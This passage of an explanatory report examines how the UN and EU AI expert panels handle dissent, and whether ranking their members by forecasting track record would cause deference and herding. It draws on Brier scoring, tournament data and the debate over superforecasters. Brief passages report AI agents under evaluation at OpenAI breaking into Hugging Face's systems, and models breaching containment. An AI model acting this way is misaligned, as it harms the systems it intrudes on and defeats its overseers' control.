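# Deference, herding and lost dissent when AI policy bodies rank their experts

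## AI expert panels and the proposal to rank their members

AI expert panels are standing groups of specialists whom governments and international bodies appoint to judge what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how good the evidence is. Two large panels started work in 2026. In February the United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 people to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 1 June the European Commission appointed 60 people to a Scientific Panel that helps it enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

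Officials want such panels to answer many questions about the future, such as whether a new model will help people break into computer networks, how soon AI agents will be able to do a week of a programmer's work, and whether humans will keep control of them. Experts disagree, sometimes widely, and officials often cannot tell from the arguments who is more likely to be right. Some people therefore propose recording each expert's predictions, comparing them with what happened and publishing the results, so that officials can give more weight to experts who have been right before.

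However, the panel's members would also see the scores. A panel is useful because its members know different things, and an expert who learns that a colleague has the best record in the room may drop an objection that nobody else could have raised. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much a record reveals, how people behave once they have seen it, and what happens under the panel's rules when a member disagrees.

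### The UN panel and its "broad consensus"

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It asked the Secretary-General to run an open call and recommend 40 people, considering outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and balance of region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the 40 were chosen, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The United States complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had picked them.

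Members serve until February 2029. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Oweke noted in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

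The panel's advice has no legal force. The General Assembly asked for one summary report a year, relevant to policy but not prescriptive, plus shorter thematic briefs when the panel sees a need. The co-chairs present the report to governments at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva. In September the panel released its first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel says its next annual report should reach governments at the New York Dialogue in May 2027. The reports have an effect only if ministers believe them, so it matters how many experts support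 each finding and how firmly.

The founding resolution provides for co-chairs, vice-chairs and working groups, but not for votes or minority statements. Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) a plenary of member states decides them. More detailed designs had been proposed. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) mentioned notes of dissenting opinions, and suggested that an advisory council approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

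The UN Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". A reader cannot tell from this whether 39 members or 25 stood behind any given sentence, or what the others thought.

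The report lists subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. Forecasts of the economy-wide effect differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new work will appear. The report describes this disagreement in the published literature, but it does not show whether the panel's 40 members disagreed with one another.

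A week after the report was published, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden objected to its "smoothed broad consensus". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that forty people from many disciplines and regions will disagree, and that much of an independent panel's value lies in showing outsiders where its members disagree. They asked the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to present competing views with the grounds for each. They also noted that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembles the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they worry that without a published method, outsiders cannot tell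 a considered judgement from the influence of a few famous members.

The critics quote the disclaimer as if no member endorsed every point, but the panel wrote only that no member has to. They also treat recording disagreement as part of the panel's mandate. The panel describes its task that way in the report, but the General Assembly asked only for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research. Neither overstatement weakens the critics' main complaint, which seems right: the same disclaimer would fit one dissenter or fifteen, so it tells a government very little about the extent of disagreement. It is unclear whether the panel has answered the critics.

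### The EU panel and its votes

The EU panel has more power and firmer rules, which are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members serve two years and may serve again. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with one to three from each country if suitable people apply. No member may be an employee or contractor of a company that provides AI models. The UN has no such bar and only required its candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest.

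The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments and described the members as experienced in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The Commission says most of them work at universities, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

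Their strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can respond to an alert by demanding documents from the developer, evaluating the model and requesting measures. The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk, and the developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

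An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 in a panel of 60. The AI Office has two weeks to process it and may close it without acting. With the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, a rapporteur (the member in charge of a particular task) can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. A minority can therefore support a request for information but cannot issue an alert or choose the rapporteur, whom officials appoint after consulting the chair.

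The Commission also required the panel to adopt rules on voting, "including through silence procedure". In the usual form of that procedure, a circulated text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The regulation does not provide for recording minority opinions. The panel's Secretariat must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, the panel's opinions and recommendations, and the conclusions of its hearings, but it is not required to publish vote counts or dissents.

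The panel could fill this gap itself, because it adopts its own rules of procedure, by simple majority and with the Secretariat's agreement. Those rules must be public, but as of early December 2026 they do not seem to be. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' biographies and declarations but no rules of procedure. The Advisory Forum, a separate body under the same Act with members from industry, civil society and academia, adopted its own rules on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

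On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to account for every instance in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result. The panel's advice now has consequences for named firms, but outsiders cannot see how many of the 60 members favoured which questions.

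### The International AI Safety Report, and one expert in three places

A third body, which produces the International AI Safety Report, handles disagreement differently. The report is a recurring survey of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, and the latest edition dates from February 2026. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which bears the report's earlier name, sets out the procedures for the first report. The chair had the final say on scope, authorship and content, down to the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees commented on drafts, and the chair and secretariat tried to bring its members to agreement. Where that failed, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in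 footnotes or an appendix. The writers also had to acknowledge where and why the wider field of experts disagrees.

The only body with a written right of dissent also gave the most power to a single person. The two may be connected, since a member who cannot block a text has more reason to want their dissent recorded in a footnote. The procedures covered only the first report, in its two iterations, and the government wanted a review before any further one. The procedures therefore do not settle what a dissenter could do in the 2026 edition.

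Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. The three are separate groups. He is the only person on both panels, and he has one of the EU panel's 60 votes. But their advice is not independent. One of the UN panel's central messages is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either make decisions about AI before the evidence is good, or wait for the evidence and find that it is too late. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for this idea. A minister who reads both documents may think that two groups of experts reached the same conclusion separately, when the UN panel took it from the report and Bengio led the work on both.

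If a public table of track records put Bengio near the top or bottom, it would affect all three bodies at once.

### What the selection rules measure

None of the selection rules described here uses forecasting accuracy. The UN resolution does not mention forecasting. Governments nominated the safety report's advisory panel, and its chair picked the writers for their backgrounds and expertise. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes "forecasting of AI capabilities and risks" among the relevant kinds of expertise, next to benchmarking and adversarial testing. But the Commission did not ask applicants what they had predicted or how their predictions had turned out. It required a doctorate or equivalent experience, professional experience and "proven scientific impact", and asked for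 a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests.

The rules also do not weight members by accuracy once they join, and every vote on a qualified alert counts equally. Officials assign the EU panel's tasks based on expertise, availability and "other factors relevant" to the work. Those factors could include a member's track record, though there is no sign that anyone has read the phrase that way.

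Panels do much besides predicting. The EU's members help design tests of AI models and advise on which legal category a model belongs in, and the UN's members read and summarise research. Governments also want their own regions represented, and will not listen otherwise. None of these aims specifically requires good forecasters. But the rules give officials no information about which of their advisers tend to be right about what a model will do next year.

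### The proposal to keep score

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of political experts, argued with colleagues in a 2014 article that forecasting tournaments reveal who is accurate on which topics. The organisers of a tournament ask everybody the same precisely worded questions, collect probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Tetlock and his colleagues also thought tournaments could improve polarised policy debates, in which people can make confident claims for years on thin evidence.

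Later proposals would extend scorekeeping beyond tournaments to public life. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, has sketched a tool for tracking the reliability of people's public statements. A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, proposes a public tracker of predictors' records. Its author concedes that the tracker could produce deference cascades, in which some people follow a highly rated predictor, others follow them, and apparently wide agreement rests on one person's judgement.

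The best argument for publishing members' track records is that panels already rank their members informally. Members know who has won a major prize, whose papers are widely cited and who chairs the panel. The Umeå researchers suspect that the UN panel's priorities follow its most prominent members, which would be deference to fame. A track record would at least measure something officials need to know, and it might help an obscure member with good judgement be heard. It is therefore unfair to compare a ranked panel with an imaginary one in which everybody speaks freely and listens equally.

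Scorekeeping would also discourage vague predictions. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel adds, agents will "soon" manage tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Nobody can score that prediction, because "soon" doesn't specify a date. To make it scoreable, a member would have to name a set of tasks, a date and a probability, and other members could then ask why the probability was 80% and not 40%.

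That example also shows that the panels' own work would contribute little to a ranking. They publish joint texts, whose sentences can't be attributed to individual members, and the UN panel noted that its September brief does not predict severe loss of control. Scores would have to come from elsewhere. Members could answer tournament questions, or someone could go through their old talks, papers and posts and decide, after the event, what probability "likely" stood for, which would depend heavily on that person's judgment. Members who had never made public predictions would have no score, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a bad score.

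A forecasting record is relevant to only part of a panel's job. When a panel considers a qualified alert, whether the model will contribute to serious harm within a year is a forecast. Whether the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk is partly a technical and legal classification, and whether a 5% chance of harm justifies the trouble an alert would cause is a value judgement. An excellent forecaster may be no better than anyone else at the other two tasks, and a single ranking would tend to obscure that.

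### Deference, herding and useful dissent

People in this debate use "track record" and "ranking" loosely. A *track record* is a person's past predictions scored against what happened. A *ranking* is an ordering of experts by track record that the panel or the public can see. If a secretariat keeps its members' scores private and uses them to weight their answers, it has track records but no ranking, and members cannot react to scores they haven't seen.

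*Deference* means moving one's stated view towards another person's because of who that person is. Changing one's mind because a colleague produced a good argument or new data is not deference. *Herding* means stating a view closer to other people's than one's own information supports. Some people herd because they think so many able colleagues are unlikely to all be wrong. Others do it to protect their reputations, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. When members speak in turn and each reasonably follows the earlier speakers, the result can be an *information cascade*, in which later speakers never reveal what they know.

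*Useful dissent* is a stated disagreement that carries information the rest of the panel lacks. It does not have to be correct. If a member disagrees and reports a test result that nobody else has seen, the dissent is useful even if the panel weighs the result and rightly votes the other way. Repeating an objection that everybody has already read and answered is not useful dissent, even when speaking up takes courage.

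Suppose that, under the EU's rules, the panel is considering a qualified alert, and 35 of its 60 members would vote for it based on their own knowledge. The members are publicly ranked, and the top five oppose the alert. Five of the 35 then switch sides because the top five have been right more often than they have. The alert now has 30 votes, one short of the 31 it needs.

Each of the five who switched may have behaved sensibly, and the top-ranked members may be right, but the AI Office receives no alert and isn't told that 35 members had their own reasons to worry. Treating silence as consent could make this worse. If the chair had circulated a draft opinion that no alert was necessary, to be adopted unless somebody objected by Friday, the doubters would have had to contradict the best forecasters on the panel, and many would probably not have objected.

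How much the panel loses here depends on what those five people knew. If they had read the same papers as everyone else and were worse at judging them, their votes added little and it was reasonable to defer to better judges. If one of them had seen the model do something alarming in a test that the top five had never heard of, the panel has lost the information it most needed. The vote count is the same in both cases, and a ranking doesn't help tell them apart because it measures how well people predicted in the past, not what they know now.

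The case is invented because no AI policy body appears to have published its members' scores or hosted a trial of ranking them. The evidence comes from people in other settings: entrants in forecasting tournaments, volunteers in laboratory groups, financial analysts, central bankers, and experts who give numerical judgements under formal procedures. Most of them predict things that become clear within months, and some have pay that depends on being right. A member of an AI panel may wait years to learn whether a warning was justified, and if the warning prevents the harm, may never learn. It is also unclear who would rank highest on AI, since even superforecasters, generalists with outstanding results in past tournaments, have underestimated how fast the technology would advance.

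## How track records are scored and how much they reveal

Most forecasting tournaments turn an expert's predictions into a track record with the Brier score. The score for each question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The expert's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better.

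### Working out a Brier score

Suppose two panel members answer the same four invented questions in January, one boldly and one cautiously.

| Question | Outcome | Bold expert | Score | Cautious expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a free model top a certain coding test this year? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will a certain AI law take effect by December? | No (0) | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
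| Will a developer report that a model left its test environment? | Yes (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the price of a certain AI chip fall by a third? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.16 |

The bold expert missed by 0.1 on the first question, a squared error of 0.01, and by 0.9 on the second, a squared error of 0.81. Both experts favored the correct outcome on three of the four questions, and the bold one was closer on all three, but her one confident mistake gave her the worse score overall. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

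The squaring gives experts a reason to be honest. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and an expert says q. She scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. David Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, shows in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for everybody. The second term is her own error, which is zero when q equals p, so on average she does best by saying what she believes.

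Scores are comparable only if people answered the same questions. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25 in a place where it rains every second day, while one who always says 10% gets a better score, 0.09, where it rains one day in ten, without being any more skilful. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. The secretariat of an AI panel therefore could not fairly compare one member's score from a geopolitical tournament with another's from a contest about AI benchmarks by putting them in one list.

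### How much of a score is luck

Aldous's formula also explains why rankings are so noisy. Suppose the true probability is 50% and an expert says 60%. Her error worsens her score by only 0.01 per question on average, but her score on any single question is either 0.16 or 0.36. Luck therefore affects her ranking more than skill does until she has answered a great many questions. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, calculated that this expert has a 16% chance of beating an imaginary rival who knows every true probability over 100 questions, and still has a 2% chance over 400.

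Real panels have no such rival, so MacKay also compared ordinary forecasters with each other. If two people's probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions have to differ by about 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Over 38 questions, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.03.

MacKay's department held a prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup. After 64 matches, he could confidently place the top 15 to 20 players only to within three to five positions either way. He won the tournament himself, by a margin of 0.002, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. A published ranking of the EU panel's 60 members would have the same uncertainty, but readers would see each member in a distinct place.

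Suppose one expert gets 70% of yes/no questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. Over n questions, the better expert leads by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.45/n), where 0.45 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4. With 38 questions, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the better expert comes out ahead only about 82% of the time. It takes about 120 questions to rank the two correctly 95% of the time. These figures assume that the questions are independent and that the two experts' mistakes are unrelated.

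If nine experts are all exactly 60% accurate, then after 38 questions the best of them will on average score about 72% and the worst about 48%. A reader would wrongly conclude that one is excellent and another is no better than chance. With 60 equally accurate experts, the top score would be about 78%.

Probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, so Brier scores should separate experts somewhat faster than this. But AI questions are rarely independent, which slows the separation down. The answers to ten questions about the test scores of next year's language models depend mostly on how fast the models improve, so an expert who guesses the pace right will get most of them right. Forty such questions may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

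### Tournament winners and famous predictions

In a large tournament, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. When two entrants were compared, one whose typical error was five points smaller than the other's scored better about three times in four. But the winner of the whole contest was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the most accurate entrants never won.

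Some weaker entrants beat the experts by luck. The most accurate entrants all give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score. Weaker entrants' answers scatter around the true probabilities, and there are so many of them that a few happen to fall closer to what actually occurred.

Aldous's result applies less strongly to a panel than to a mass tournament. When he assumed that even the best entrants were wrong by 15 points, better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one would expect. That case seems closer to AI, where it is hard to believe that anybody is close to the true probabilities. He also assumed that entrants' errors were unrelated, but people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. And a panel of 40 or 60 has fewer weak members who might score well by luck.

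There is also evidence that forecasting skill is real. In the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, the top performers stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two more years, when they would have fallen back to the average if they had only been lucky. The organisers had put them together in elite teams, which may explain part of their continued accuracy. Their records were convincing because they covered so many questions, and no member of an AI panel is likely to match that number on AI.

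Informal reputations often rest on much less evidence than a tournament provides, sometimes on one famous prediction. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to striking news predict them often and are occasionally right. Many of the people who correctly predicted a given surprise will therefore be habitual overreactors. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warned that we could end up giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks".

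They tested the argument in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the Wall Street Journal. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the forecaster with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. That forecaster's predictions missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another economist correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

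This applies to AI with one reservation. Denrell and Fang's argument depends on extreme outcomes being rare, but in AI, outcomes that most forecasters considered extreme have happened repeatedly. Someone who predicted several of them may have understood something that others missed. An official can find out only by also counting that person's failed predictions, which is the best reason for keeping complete records.

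### What the 2022 tournament found

The closest thing to a test on an AI panel's own subjects is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers also tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and mostly they could not. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarised how the participants had done.

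Superforecasters and domain experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one assuming that nothing would change and another extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and cautious forecasts are hard to beat on such questions. The median of all participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

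Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
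| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts gave the real outcomes a probability of 24.6%, about two and a half times as much as superforecasters did. That is a big difference, though the experts' forecasts were not good either. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

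On green technology, by contrast, forecasters expected too much, and domain experts expected the most. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Domain experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. An overall score averages these results and would make the two groups look equally accurate. An AI panel would need to score AI questions separately, which would leave it even fewer questions to score.

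### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Suppose a panel's secretariat publishes its members' scores, and officials then ask how likely humans are to lose control of AI this century. Giving the more accurate members extra weight would, on average, leave the panel's estimate about where it was, because accurate forecasters in the tournament were neither more nor less worried than inaccurate ones.

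Publishing the ranking could change the answer the body reaches, because members and officials may defer to whoever is at the top. That person's view of long-run risk would be more or less a random draw from the group's views. The second-placed member might disagree completely, and the gap between their scores might be luck.

Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions despite this result. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, and with 38 questions, luck could hide a real connection. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes only that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term assessments are more credible. The next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

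Many of a panel's questions fall between these extremes, such as whether a new model will contribute to a serious cyberattack within two years. A good short-run record is probably better evidence of accuracy on these questions than on questions about 2100, but the tournament has no data on this yet.

### How forecasters have changed since 2022

Track records also go out of date, because people learn from being wrong. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it will follow their forecasts for three years. AI policy bodies lack a large set of comparable predictions about AI by people who know the subject, and LEAP should eventually produce one.

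In spring 2026 LEAP asked its members when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

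Both groups also expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do on some near-term questions. LEAP asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. An official who relied on the 2022 results would have expected superforecasters to predict slower progress than experts, and would have been wrong within four years.

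AI progress still surprises both groups. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete at that success rate took people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that both groups expected by the end of the year had already happened.

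Another weakness of scoring people on the AGI question is that its answer depends on whether more than half of LEAP's own members agree that AGI exists. Forecasters are therefore predicting their colleagues' future opinions as well as events. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after critics pointed out that it had blurred the difference between the two for one question. If an AI panel kept score this way, a member with an unusual view could lose points because most colleagues disagreed.

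### The dispute over superforecasters

A government that wanted advisers with a proven record would probably think of superforecasters first. People who work on AI risk disagree sharply about whether superforecasters' record should count for anything on AI.

Some people think a superforecaster's opinion about AI should barely change anybody's mind. They accept four reasons for deferring to a person: a good record in the same subject, training in a field such as mathematics that reliably weeds out people who are wrong, a habit of making arguments that turn out to be sound, or much greater intelligence combined with honesty. They think superforecasters fail on all four when it comes to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics and then repeatedly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Some people who have questioned them about AI risk found that they hardly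 knew the main arguments and relied on general points, such as how rarely new technology causes extinction.

These sceptics also point to open AI forecasting contests such as the AI 2025 survey, where the top entrants whose names they recognised were AI risk specialists. They admit this evidence is biased, since they are more likely to recognise people from their own field.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. That result alone proves little, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but a long series of surprises in the same direction is hard to put down to luck.

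Defenders of superforecasters agree that the missed benchmarks count against them, but question how much. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on technical progress, regulation and how quickly firms adopt the technology, and nobody has a proven record on all three. A person who predicted test scores well may know little about regulation or adoption. The defenders also say that the lack of a clear expert does not entitle people to trust their own opinion more, though many think it does. They add that anyone who ignores superforecasters because their arguments seem bad is judging those arguments by the views in dispute. The sceptics reply that everybody has to use their own judgment to assess arguments, and that they have other reasons for discounting superforecasters.

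The evidence that superforecasters generally outperform specialists is also weaker than its reputation suggests. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that compared the two. Superforecasters' often-cited 30% margin over intelligence analysts, who had secret information, came from an algorithm that combined and weighted the forecasts of a much larger pool of people, most of them not superforecasters. In the study behind that figure, the average forecaster did notably worse than the analysts. The reviewers thought it plausible (40%) that expertise matters more in complex subjects like machine learning.

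The sceptics seem to be right about short-run AI progress. Domain experts did better in 2022, and there is little reason to trust a generalist about next year's models over a specialist with a good record on last year's. But accuracy in the same tournament was not linked to beliefs about long-run risk, which undermines the authority of AI specialists on that subject too. A panel deciding whom to trust on AI would learn more from each member's recent AI forecasts than from whether they are a superforecaster.

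### AI systems as a comparison

Officials could also compare their experts with AI systems, which now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. For *ForecastBench* (2024), an ongoing test of AI forecasting, researchers recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a list of 200. They worked alone at first, then saw and discussed each other's forecasts from about halfway through.

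In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method it uses to account for the time since then becomes less reliable as that time grows.

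Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, put more emphasis on that weakness in *Not So Fast*. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", although the original design included a group stage. Its stronger objection was that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

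*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, supports that objection. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions to assess, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given. None beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants, since a few out of 527 would beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

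In the most recent comparison, the bots faced live human opponents. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin statistically no different from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's own summer tournament in late August.

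These results make a good record less informative about the person who holds it. The runner-up in MacKay's World Cup tournament was his head of department, who had simply submitted probabilities based on bookmakers' odds. A panel member could now do the same with an AI system's forecasts. She would earn an excellent Brier score but add no information that the panel's secretariat couldn't get by running the system itself.

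### Status as a guide to accuracy

Panels already rank their members informally by status, so it matters whether status predicts accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Online workers did a simple task under different incentives, such as extra pay or comparisons with other workers. Then 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, predicted how hard people had worked under 15 of those incentives.

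Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Having published on the topic of a particular incentive made no difference to accuracy, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to be significantly more accurate. If members of an AI panel make the same assumption, they already defer to each other for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

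DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on a trial question about one incentive did help predict accuracy on the others. Students and online workers who came 100 points closer on the first came about 30 points closer on the rest. For academics, the gain was only 9 points. A top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students chosen this way beat the academics by 15%, but choosing the best academics this way improved accuracy much less.

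Predicting how hard online workers will try is very different from predicting what AI will do, and these academics learned the results quickly. But like the members of an AI panel, they had already passed a demanding selection, which leaves smaller differences in skill to detect with a score. On this evidence, an official would learn a little from a panel member's past scores and nothing useful from the member's citations.

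## How much weight a better record deserves

A secretariat that trusts its members' track records still has to decide how much more the best member's opinion should count than anyone else's. For yes/no questions, this problem has an exact answer if members form their views independently.

### The best weights for independent votes

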